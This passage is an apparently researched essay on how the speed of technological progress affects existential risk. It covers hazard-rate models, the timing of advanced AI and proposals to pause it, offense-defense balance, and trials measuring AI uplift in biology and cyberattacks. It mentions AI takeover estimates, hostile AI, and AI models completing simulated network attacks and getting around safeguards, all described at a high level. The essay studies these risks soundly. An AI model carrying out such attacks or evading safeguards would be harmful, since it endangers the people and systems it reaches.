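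Trammell and Aschenbrenner use "acceleration" to mean faster movement through the same sequence of technologies. A policy that sped up vaccines and held back tools for engineering pathogens would change the sequence. They accept that such a policy may well reduce the existential risk from pandemics more than any change in overall speed.

### Adding up risk by technology instead of by year

In their simplest model, nobody makes any policy and the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Cumulative risk X is the hazard rate added up over time. But technology that keeps advancing passes through every level exactly once, so the same total can be added up over levels of technology instead:

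X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Ȧ is the speed of progress, or how far technology advances in a year, so 1/Ȧ is the number of years humanity spends on each unit of progress. Doubling the speed over some stretch of progress halves the risk from that stretch and leaves the risk from every other stretch unchanged.

Suppose humanity must pass through three stages of technology before it is safe. Each stage lasts 50 years, with hazard rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 percent a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.3, which gives a 74 percent chance of survival. At twice the speed, each stage lasts 25 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.15, and the chance of survival is 86 percent. People on the faster path would see the hazard rate quadruple after 25 years instead of 50, and they might well conclude that acceleration had made them less safe.

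If cumulative risk is finite, any acceleration lowers it. If it is infinite, a catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that, but a permanent one might make survival possible. For example, suppose the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology grows in proportion to time, the hazard rate falls as 1/t and cumulative risk is infinite. If technology grows with the square of time, the hazard rate falls as 1/t² and cumulative risk is finite.

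This result applies only if later stages also arrive sooner. If people adopted a more dangerous technology for a year and then gave it up, and everything else arrived on its old schedule, they would add a year of extra danger without shortening any other stage.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out the size of the effect with their simulation, in which humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving from today onwards. They imagine technology jumping overnight to the level it would otherwise reach in ten years, which is a 22 percent increase. The hazard rate rises at once from 0.1 to 0.122 percent a year. But humanity skips ten years of risk, which would have added up to:

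0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt = 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) = 0.011

Removing this much cumulative risk multiplies the chance of survival by e^0.011, or 1.011, which raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The simulation includes an optimal safety policy, but the planner spends nothing on safety during those ten years, so the skipped risk would be the same without the policy.

That is a small gain from an enormous change. In the same simulation, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk raises the chance of survival by about one percentage point. A more realistic acceleration, in which technology grows by 2.2 percent a year instead of 2 percent for a decade, would save about one year and add only 0.07 percentage points. The calculation supports the case against slowing everything down for safety more than it supports faster growth as a safety strategy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that it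 is not an argument against regulating how people use dangerous technologies.

### What happens if progress stops

If technology stopped advancing at a level with some risk, the hazard rate would stay above zero forever. At 0.1 percent a year, the simulation's rate for today, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 5,000. Aschenbrenner writes in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

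Returning to an earlier level of technology would not reduce risk for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sets the world back to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate was perhaps much lower then, but people would largely have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers again. If this kept happening, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

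However, an eventual catastrophe may be a long way off, and stopping technological progress could delay it. Suppose the pessimists are right and the hazard rate rises in step with technology forever, from 0.1 percent a year today. The table shows how long humanity's chance of survival would take to fall to 50 percent.

| What technology does from now on | Years until survival falls to 50% |
|---|---|
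| Stops advancing | 693 |
| Grows 2% a year | 135 |
| Grows 4% a year | 84 |

The chance of surviving forever is zero in every row, so speed makes no difference by Trammell and Aschenbrenner's measure. Someone who cares how long humanity lasts would prefer the first row. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge a similar case in their model with policy. If people's desire for safety does not grow fast enough as they get richer, acceleration can shorten humanity's expected lifespan, because a society that stagnated at a low level of technology might face very little danger.

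Faster growth also raises the hazard rate in Growiec and Prettner's scenario where advanced AI runs the world and nobody reduces the rising risk of extinction. A planner with a γ above 1 would accept very little of this risk, however fast the economy grew.

Ord's view of advancing progress also depends on whether faster progress brings forward the end of humanity. If humanity will end on a fixed date, a ten-year leap in technology replaces ten years at today's level with ten years at a much higher one. If humanity will end when it reaches a certain technology, the leap only makes its future ten years shorter.

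The case for faster progress therefore depends on accepting the time-of-perils view. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their simplest model gives no reason to accept it. They write that anyone relying on that model alone would be accelerating "on the blind hope" that the rise in risk eventually reverses. They look for a better reason in the tendency of societies to become more willing to pay for safety as they grow richer.

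### When each advance carries its own risk

So far the danger has come from having a technology. If it comes from developing one, passing through the stages faster may not help, because humanity still has to make every transition. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent transition risk by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ:

δ = δ̄ A^α Ȧ^ζ

Here α measures how much riskier later advances are than earlier ones. The risk from each unit of progress is the risk per unit of time multiplied by the time that progress takes, 1/Ȧ, which gives δ̄ A^α Ȧ^(ζ−1). Without policy, acceleration therefore raises risk if ζ is above 1 and lowers it if ζ is below 1, whatever the value of α.

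| ζ | Hazard rate if progress doubles in speed | Total risk from the same advances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | unchanged | × 0.5 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| 1 | × 2 | unchanged |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 |

ζ would be above 1 if people learned from each invention how to make the next one safer, but needed time to do it. It would be below 1 if inventions that arrived together tended to protect people from one another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not estimate its value.

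Charles Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model and his 2024 model of the "AI dilemma" both correspond to a ζ of exactly 1. In the 2024 model, a society chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. Humanity has an 82 percent chance of survival if the AI runs for 20 years at a risk of 1 percent a year, and the same chance if a faster AI makes the same progress in ten years at 2 percent a year.

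In Jones's models, slowing technological progress doesn't change the total risk, but stopping it can reduce that risk. Ten experiments, each with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, leave a 90 percent chance of survival whether they take ten years or a thousand, but stopping after five leaves 95 percent. Jones finds that if the value people place on extra consumption falls fast enough as they get richer, they should at some point stop developing technology altogether. A commenter in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* similarly argued that drawing balls from Bostrom's urn faster means facing the same risk sooner.

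Most technologies probably carry some state risk and some transition risk, so the safest speed may lie between stopping and going as fast as possible. Suppose a stretch of technology would add 0.04 of state risk and 0.01 of transition risk at today's speed, and ζ is 2. Doubling the speed halves the state risk and doubles the transition risk, so the total falls from 0.05 to its minimum of 0.04. If the two figures are swapped, the safest speed is half of today's. Stopping is never safest when some state risk remains, because humanity would face that risk forever.

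*Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, comments on the December 2025 revision of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. It quotes a passage to the effect that the safest speed of progress is above zero, and concludes that slowing down usually makes civilisation less safe. This does not follow, because the safest speed could be above zero and still be below the present one. In the revision's abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the more careful claim that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and "may easily be high".

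Policy can also change how acceleration affects risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model with an optimal planner, acceleration can lower risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1, because a faster and more dangerous period justifies stricter precautions. But this result depends partly on precautions that cover many experiments at once, such as pandemic monitoring. It would be weaker if every laboratory had to buy its own safety equipment, and they expect it would disappear in other plausible models.

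### When safety keeps its own pace

The change-of-variables result also assumes that everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply a counterexample in which it does not:

δ = A × x, where x = 1/(1 + t)²

The safety factor x stands for policies and tools that improve over time, regardless of how fast other technology advances. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2), and cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k) as long as k is below 1. With k = 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 14 percent chance of survival. With k = 0.8, cumulative risk is 5 and the chance of survival is below 1 percent. If k is 1 or more, cumulative risk grows without limit and the chance of survival falls to zero.

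Stagnation is the safest path in this example. With k = 0, technology stands still while safety keeps improving, and the chance of survival is 37 percent. So the claim that stagnation makes catastrophe certain holds only if nothing outside technology can keep reducing the danger.

The same commenter in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* mentions two similar, long-standing arguments about AI. Wei Dai argues that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and currently receives less effort, so slower growth would leave more time to work on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that work on unsafe AGI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AGI, and gains more from extra computing power. If he is right, a richer, faster-growing world would speed up the dangerous work more than the safety work.

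The mismatch could become extreme if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, while institutions adapted no faster than they do now. Suppose that ten dangerous inventions would normally arrive over a century, one every ten years, and that each creates a hazard of 0.1 percent a year for the ten years governments take to bring it under control. The table compares this case with one in which the same inventions arrive one a year.

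| New inventions | How governments respond | Total years of exposure | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | Ten years each | 100 | 90% |
| One a year | One year each | 10 | 99% |
| One a year | Ten years each, all at once | 100 | 90% |
| One a year | Ten years each, one after another | 505 | 60% |

If governments speed up as much as inventors, the compressed century is much safer than the ordinary one, as the simplest model predicts. If each invention still takes ten years to control but governments can work on all of them at once, the risk is the same as before. The risk rises in the last row, where governments deal with inventions one at a time. The tenth invention arrives after nine years, but they do not finish dealing with it until year 100. To keep the chance of survival at 90 percent, they would have to work almost four times as fast.

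Real governments fall between the last two rows. Ministries and treaty bodies can work in parallel, but a few heads of state have to approve the most important agreements, and they can attend to only so many crises at once.

### How long to wait for advanced AI

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a trade-off in delaying the first superintelligence, which would be a transition risk. A delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but natural and human-made state risks keep accumulating, and other dangerous technologies may arrive first. After superintelligence, total risk would probably stop rising, because either a catastrophe would have happened or the AI could prevent later ones.

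Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, turned this into a rule. Waiting to launch AGI is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the yearly risk from everything else. Ord estimates the risk from AI at 10 percent and the risk from everything else at 7.4 percent a century, or about 0.077 percent a year. Under these estimates, if safety research removes 5 percent of the remaining AI risk each year and a successful AI would end all other risk, humanity should wait nearly 40 years, until the AI risk has fallen to about 1.5 percent. Its chance of survival would be almost 96 percent, compared with 90 percent if it launched at once.

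Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that people who cared mainly about their own survival would accept much larger risks, so sharing safety techniques with them might encourage them to launch and would not always reduce existential risk.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch superintelligence from the point of view of people now alive. He compares the decision to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, rather than to Russian roulette. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would extend average life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Launching immediately therefore raises life expectancy if the chance x that the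 AI kills everyone is below about 97 percent, since (1 − x) × 1,400 must exceed 40.

That calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If people can also wait for safety research, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years. An early launch makes more sense when safety research progresses very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. The best delay is longest when the initial risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. Caring less about distant benefits generally lengthens it, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life today.

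Bostrom's delays are short mainly because he counts ordinary deaths as a reason not to wait. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, about 2.5 percent die each year, which is over thirty times the existential hazard in the calculation based on Ord's figures. With that death rate, and the same 10 percent AI risk falling by 5 percent a year, Binder's rule implies launching immediately. Two people could agree about every risk and still disagree by decades about when to launch if one gives priority to saving the present generation and the other to humanity's survival.

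In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he had planned to study which timing would minimise existential risk, but left this for future work. His paper therefore does not show that haste would make humanity more likely to survive. He also mentions his 2003 article, which argued that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they lowered existential risk.

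In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads both this paper and a recent one by Amodei as arguments for "AI accelerationism", which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Amodei has since publicly argued for slowing down.

### Proposals to pace AI development

In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), Amodei argues that slower gains in capability could give researchers a year or two more to work on alignment, understand what happens inside AI systems, and test them. He adds that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could a few years earlier.

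Gan's working paper of November 2026 examines this idea alongside four proposals from the AI Futures Project. Under the first, developers would stop improving their best models for a while. Under the second, they would set aside minimum shares of their computing power for customers and for safety research (70 and 25 percent in the project's example). Under the third, they would use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Under the fourth, outside assessors would hold the existential risk from each company below a ceiling, such as 1 percent a month.

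Gan's model combines state risk with transition risk that has a ζ of 1, so slower progress adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. Slower progress can reduce total risk only if people use the extra time to make AI safer. When Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares of computing power raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Restricting AI research to older models, with a 21-month lag in Gan's version, raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes late, when the systems are most dangerous.

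A year-long pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if the research is useless, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and developers later pass through the dangerous levels more quickly. A pause that begins after month 12.8 of the 18-month period raises the risk, because a more dangerous system is already running while developers wait. If ζ were above 1, the rush after an early pause could also raise the risk.

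Effective safety research can reduce the risk far more. In one policy, developers use all their computing power for safety research for a year, then follow the original path of development a year late. Because computing power quadruples during that year, development takes an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and they use the rest for safety. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers receive no AI services for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have had over five years.

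The 8 percent figure is based on safety research being only 69 percent as productive as in the 75 percent figure. At the higher productivity, the policy would leave a risk of 2 percent. Customers would lose less under a version that starts with seven and a half months of safety research. They would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and the risk would be 8 percent at the higher productivity.

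All of these numbers come from judgments. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75 percent, the 18 months and the estimate that strict safety rules would reduce the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats those rules as equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculates that, for the pause to reduce the risk that much, a month of safety research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Nobody has measured the true figure, and the starting risk is just as uncertain. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

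In Gan's model, the case for an early pause depends much less on how productive safety research is than the low final risk does. At the start of the period, the existing system adds only about 0.002 of cumulative risk per month, while nearly 1.4 still lies ahead. A month of research that removes 8.3 percent of later hazard would cut cumulative risk by about 0.12. A short early pause devoted to safety research would therefore still reduce risk if the research were only a fortieth as productive as assumed. But at half the assumed productivity, no policy could keep within Gan's limits on both monthly hazard and delay. The case for a pause also depends on the assumption that systems at the start are nearly harmless.

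Bostrom and Gan also disagree about when a pause would be most useful. Bostrom thinks that under many assumptions it is best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research does the most good at the beginning, reducing the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Waiting helps substantially only if both safety research on stronger models is much more productive and half of what researchers learn from early models stops being useful later. The best pause then starts in month 9 and leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Researchers could learn a good deal about which view is right by testing how well safety methods developed on one generation of models work on the next.

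Gan assumes that developers obey the rules and represents their rivals only by a limit on delay. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the race itself. In its model, giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of disaster from AGI depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Companies expect to gain from reaching AGI when the market is below that size, but they keep racing above it even though they expect to lose by reaching AGI. Limiting their resources would therefore delay AGI whatever the market size, but could make it more dangerous on one side of the critical size.

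## Whether protection can keep up with destructive power

The speed of progress would matter much less if people could reliably protect themselves against whatever they invented. The future reading of the driver claim, that further technology will raise the risk, depends on whether they can. A simple model shows how much protection would have to improve:

hazard rate = number of capable groups × chance that each attempts an attack × share of attacks that get through

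Suppose 1,000 groups could each launch an attack that would end humanity if nobody stopped it. Each group has a 0.1 percent chance per century of trying, and protection blocks 90 percent of attempts. The hazard rate is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.1 per century. If the technology then becomes cheap enough for 10,000 groups, the hazard rate rises to 1, and humanity's chance of surviving the century falls from 90 percent to 37 percent. Protection would have to block 99 percent of attempts to keep the hazard rate at 0.1.

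| Capable groups | Blocking needed to hold the hazard rate at 0.1 per century | Blocking needed for a risk of 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99.999% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

The last column uses the lowest post-peril risk in Thorstad's table. Blocking rates this high may be achievable, because the failure rates of independent layers of protection multiply. Three independent layers that each stop 80 percent of attacks let only 0.8 percent through, and a fourth that stops 90 percent would offset a tenfold increase in access. But if 1 percent of attacks exploit a weakness common to every layer, adding layers cannot raise the share blocked above 99 percent.

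Governments can also work on the other two factors, by controlling dangerous materials or by finding would-be attackers early. The factors also affect one another. Strong protection may discourage people from attacking, but those who still try will look for the weakest point, so a defence that stops 99 percent of random attempts may stop a much smaller share of deliberate ones. Accidents count as attempts in this model, since protection has to contain an escaped pathogen whether or not anyone meant to release it.

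### When both sides invest more

Economic growth and better tools help both attackers and defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when both sides invest more. They found that in ground invasions and some cyberattacks, extra investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because an army can go around it. Doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it much more than twice as useful.

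Their cyberattack model concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the developers do not. Suppose a program has F flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds and repairs D. If each side finds flaws at random, the expected number of zero days is:

A × (1 − D/F)

The table applies this formula to a program with ten flaws.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Zero days if the defender finds as many | Zero days if the defender finds only 2 |
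|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 |

When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so a bit more searching gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. When both search thoroughly, the defender has already repaired nearly everything the attacker finds. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that this helps only if organisations invest in defence. The last column shows the outcome for an organisation that does not invest.

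The result also depends on the number of flaws staying fixed. If the program had 20 flaws, the effort that eliminated every zero day in the table would leave five. Developers keep adding code, so defenders gain only if they find flaws faster than developers create them. The same is true of technology in general, since each new invention may give attackers an option that existing protection does not cover.

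Missile defence is an exception to the pattern. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target. If an attacker fires ten missiles at a ship and the defender fires ten interceptors, one missile gets through on average. If both fire a hundred, ten get through. To keep the average at one, the defender needs 200 interceptors, which is twenty times as many interceptors for ten times as many missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever put enough interceptors in the air to block every path, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

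They leave pathogens to future work. Whether defenders could cover every gap against pathogens probably depends on the kind of protection. A vaccine works against one pathogen or a few related ones, and the number of possible pathogens is enormous. Clean air in every building would hinder all airborne pathogens at once, but not those that spread in other ways.

History offers little guidance on whether attack or defence will gain. Maxwell Tabarrok, the critic of Bostrom's urn, has argued that the balance between them rarely changes, citing a graph in which death rates from conflict have no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure this balance. In the model above, for instance, deaths would stay level if ten times as many groups could attack but each became a tenth as likely to try. The level death rate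 would then reflect political success rather than protection.

### Choosing what to develop first

Bostrom proposes differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) develops the idea and distinguishes three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, reduce the harm that another technology can do. Safety technologies, such as electronic locks on nuclear warheads, make the dangerous technology itself safer. Substitutes, such as low-emission energy in place of coal, do the same job with less risk.

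Suppose a new weapon will arrive ten years before the protection against it, and each unprotected year carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The total risk over those ten years is nearly 10 percent. Bringing the protection forward by four years and delaying the weapon by three would cut the risk to 3 percent, even though both technologies still arrive.

This requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), a retitled, peer-reviewed version of the paper, concludes that both are sometimes possible. The working paper adds that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely. Tabarrok's point that nobody can foresee an invention's distant uses is therefore a weaker objection to it. Governments could wait until the danger was visible, although this works only if the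 first catastrophe is survivable.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, promotes a similar programme called d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. The programme covers protection against physical attack, disease, cyberattack and misinformation. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin reports progress on open-source vaccines and growing recognition of the value of healthy indoor air. He also praises Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts.

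Decentralised protection is an alternative to the surveillance in Bostrom's most detailed example. An air filter protects the people in a building whoever governs them, and nobody can use it to find dissidents. Buterin's list shows that people are building defences, but it does not show that these defences are catching up with the threats.

### Protection that can also do harm

Asteroid deflection is the standard example of a dual-use technology, one that can both protect people and harm them. Sagan warned in *Pale Blue Dot* that anybody able to push a dangerous asteroid away from the Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. Many more asteroids pass close to the Earth than hit it, so there would be more opportunities to cause an impact than to prevent one.

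Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million over the next century. A deflection system that eliminated this risk would still make humanity less safe if the chance of catastrophic misuse were above one in a million. Misuse may well be less likely than that, since an attacker would probably need years of work in space and would face the same catastrophe as everyone else. But the natural risk is so low that even a tiny chance of misuse matters. It would be safer to build telescopes first, which give an attacker much less help, and to build a deflection system only if they found an asteroid on a collision course.

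People pursuing differential technological development therefore have to distinguish between defences against the same threat, because some help attackers more than others. Vaccine research can involve studying how pathogens evade the immune system, which may help someone design a pathogen that does so, whereas better ventilation gives an attacker almost no help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example from computing, where AI tools that detect software flaws can also help malicious actors exploit them.

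Even a purely defensive device can increase danger by changing how rivals behave. According to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, technologies have no fixed balance between attack and defence, and missile defences can be very destabilising. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles, and one builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield would hardly matter against a full first strike by the rival. But if the country with the shield struck first and destroyed 900 of its rival's missiles, it could stop the remaining 100. The rival therefore has a reason to build more missiles or to attack early.

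The essay concludes that peace comes more from statecraft than from innovation. It makes a partial exception for AI and biotechnology, where it describes some defensive work as very promising. The exception is reasonable for disease, because vaccinating a country's people does not make its neighbours easier to conquer. The objection would apply again if a country vaccinated only its own side against a weapon it planned to use.

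### Biological threats and protection

Earlier detection is valuable because infections can grow exponentially. If cases double every week, a monitoring system that finds an outbreak four weeks sooner finds it at a sixteenth of the size. Health officials can then trace and isolate contacts while there are few of them. A pathogen that spread for a long time without causing symptoms would be harder to catch, unless the system looked for unfamiliar genetic material as well as sick people.

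Air cleaning could stop an outbreak without blocking every infection. If each infected person would normally infect three others, the outbreak shrinks once protection prevents more than two thirds of those infections. If air cleaning and face masks each halved the number of infections, together they would reduce it from three to 0.75. For a disease as contagious as measles, where one person can infect about 15 others, protection would have to prevent over 93 percent of infections. Filters and ultraviolet lamps can work against a pathogen nobody has identified, but only where people have installed them.

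Vaccines can give stronger protection, but they take time. Researchers published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain began mass vaccination about eleven months later. Vaccine developers have since set a target of 100 days. If cases doubled every week during that time, 100 cases would become about two million, so even with a vaccine that fast, other protections would have to slow the outbreak first.

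But AI might increase the number of people able to make a dangerous pathogen. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether it does. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that modelled making a virus.

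AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the core series of tasks. Before the trial, biologists and superforecasters had predicted that 27 percent would do so with AI and 12 percent without it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at the one task where Hong and colleagues could test this.

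However, so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They afterwards added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. People with AI also tended to get further before failing.

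If the number of capable groups rose by the same factors, blocking would have to rise from 90 percent to 93 percent to hold risk steady under the central estimate, and to 96 percent at the top of the range. The trial can't show how many more people would become capable. Hong and colleagues split the work into separate tasks and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder. They also studied only novices, and trained biologists might gain more because they can recognise a wrong answer.

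The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models far outperform people with doctorates on its biology questions. It adds that knowledge alone is not enough for models to help in a laboratory as well as those people can, which fits the trial's result. AISI has also found that models have become considerably better at helping with laboratory problems, so their practical usefulness may be catching up with their ability to answer questions.

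### Cyberattacks and software repair

Progress in attack is easier to measure in cybersecurity. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates how long human experts would need for each of a set of hacking tasks. It then calculates the task length at which an AI model working alone succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, that length was 16 minutes.

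In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling every year. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase every year. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time, so the tests can no longer measure its limit.

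AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. The trade magazine Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company. Two years earlier, the best models had struggled with beginner-level tasks. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten on a second network that no model had beaten before. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access inside them. The results show how quickly attackers' tools are improving but not how often they would defeat a competent security team.

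A trial of human attackers found much less. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to AI models from 2025, including GPT-5. Most effects were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for participants with technical skills.

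The two sets of results are compatible because the trial tested older models as assistants, whereas AISI tested newer ones working alone. Whether AI assists or works alone could matter a great deal in the attack-and-blocking model. If AI only assists, the number of capable groups depends on how many people can use its help well. If it can carry out the attack alone, the number depends mainly on how many people can access it and bypass its safeguards.

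Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in this with recent models, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published advice on using AI this way. AI can also repair flaws. In the final of a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them.

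A software patch protects people only once they install it. If AI cuts the time to write a patch from a week to an hour but a hospital still takes two months to install it, the hospital is exposed for almost as long as before. It may even be in more danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Large technology companies might therefore reach the safe end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve while many hospitals, schools and small firms remain near its peak.

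Disclosure has usually helped defenders more in software than in war. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) discusses the legal scholar Peter Swire's explanation that programmers who learn of a flaw can change the code, and that flaws are hard to keep secret anyway. An army that published the location of its landmines would learn very little from outsiders.

### AI tools for protection

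Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) for deliberately speeding up protective uses of AI. It calls rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk today, but thinks particular AI tools could help people deal with the danger. It sorts the most promising tools into three groups.

| Group | Examples | How they could reduce the hazard rate |
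|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Forecasting, fact-checking | Warn people of a danger in time to prepare |
| Coordination | Negotiation, checking compliance with treaties | Reduce the number of capable groups and their reasons to attack |
| Specific risks | Alignment research, information security, screening for dangerous pathogens, disease monitoring | Keep dangerous abilities from spreading, and block more attacks |

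Forethought expects the market to produce many of these tools eventually, but it thinks that bringing an important one forward by months could be enough. If the length of the tasks attackers can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as in AISI's February estimate, a defence that arrives six months late faces attackers who can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. Researchers can gain time by collecting training data for a protective tool before AI is good enough to use it, or by persuading hospitals and governments to prepare for it.

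Building protective tools has a practical advantage over delaying dangerous ones, because one group can build a tool without anyone else's agreement, while delay often requires consensus. But getting a protective tool adopted can still require wide agreement. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, works only if nearly every supplier does it, because a malicious customer will look for one that does not.

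Forethought accepts that the coordination tools might help a small group seize and keep power, let people extort others with credible threats, or commit humanity to choices it later regrets. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also consider whether speeding up useful applications might speed up AI as a whole. That concern applies more to general forecasting or research systems, which companies would want for many other purposes, than to a system that checks DNA orders.

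The tools for alignment research matter most if the attacker is an AI. Even successful alignment research might not be enough, since *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* concludes that it is uncertain whether aligned AI could stop hostile AI.

### Why software may be a poor guide to biology

A software company can repair a flaw once and send the repair to millions of computers. Its programmers can test a patch thousands of times in a day and withdraw it if it fails. Nobody can update the human immune system that way. Doctors have to test a vaccine on people, manufacturers have to make billions of doses, and health workers have to deliver them. An organisation can often restore its data from a backup after a cyberattack, but deaths cannot be reversed.

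A lead in AI may also be worth less in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) considers whether developers with the best models could protect everyone else as weaker models spread. It warns that even a very capable protein-structure prediction system may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

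Defenders have some advantages in biology that they lack in cybersecurity. Physical work still slows biological attackers down, as the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests, while people can copy a working cyberattack with almost no effort. Clean air also works against airborne pathogens that nobody has thought of, whereas a software patch repairs only the flaw it was written for. Defenders in biology may therefore do better by making it physically hard for any pathogen to spread than by trying to respond to each new one as quickly as programmers patch each new flaw.

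### What would show that defence is gaining

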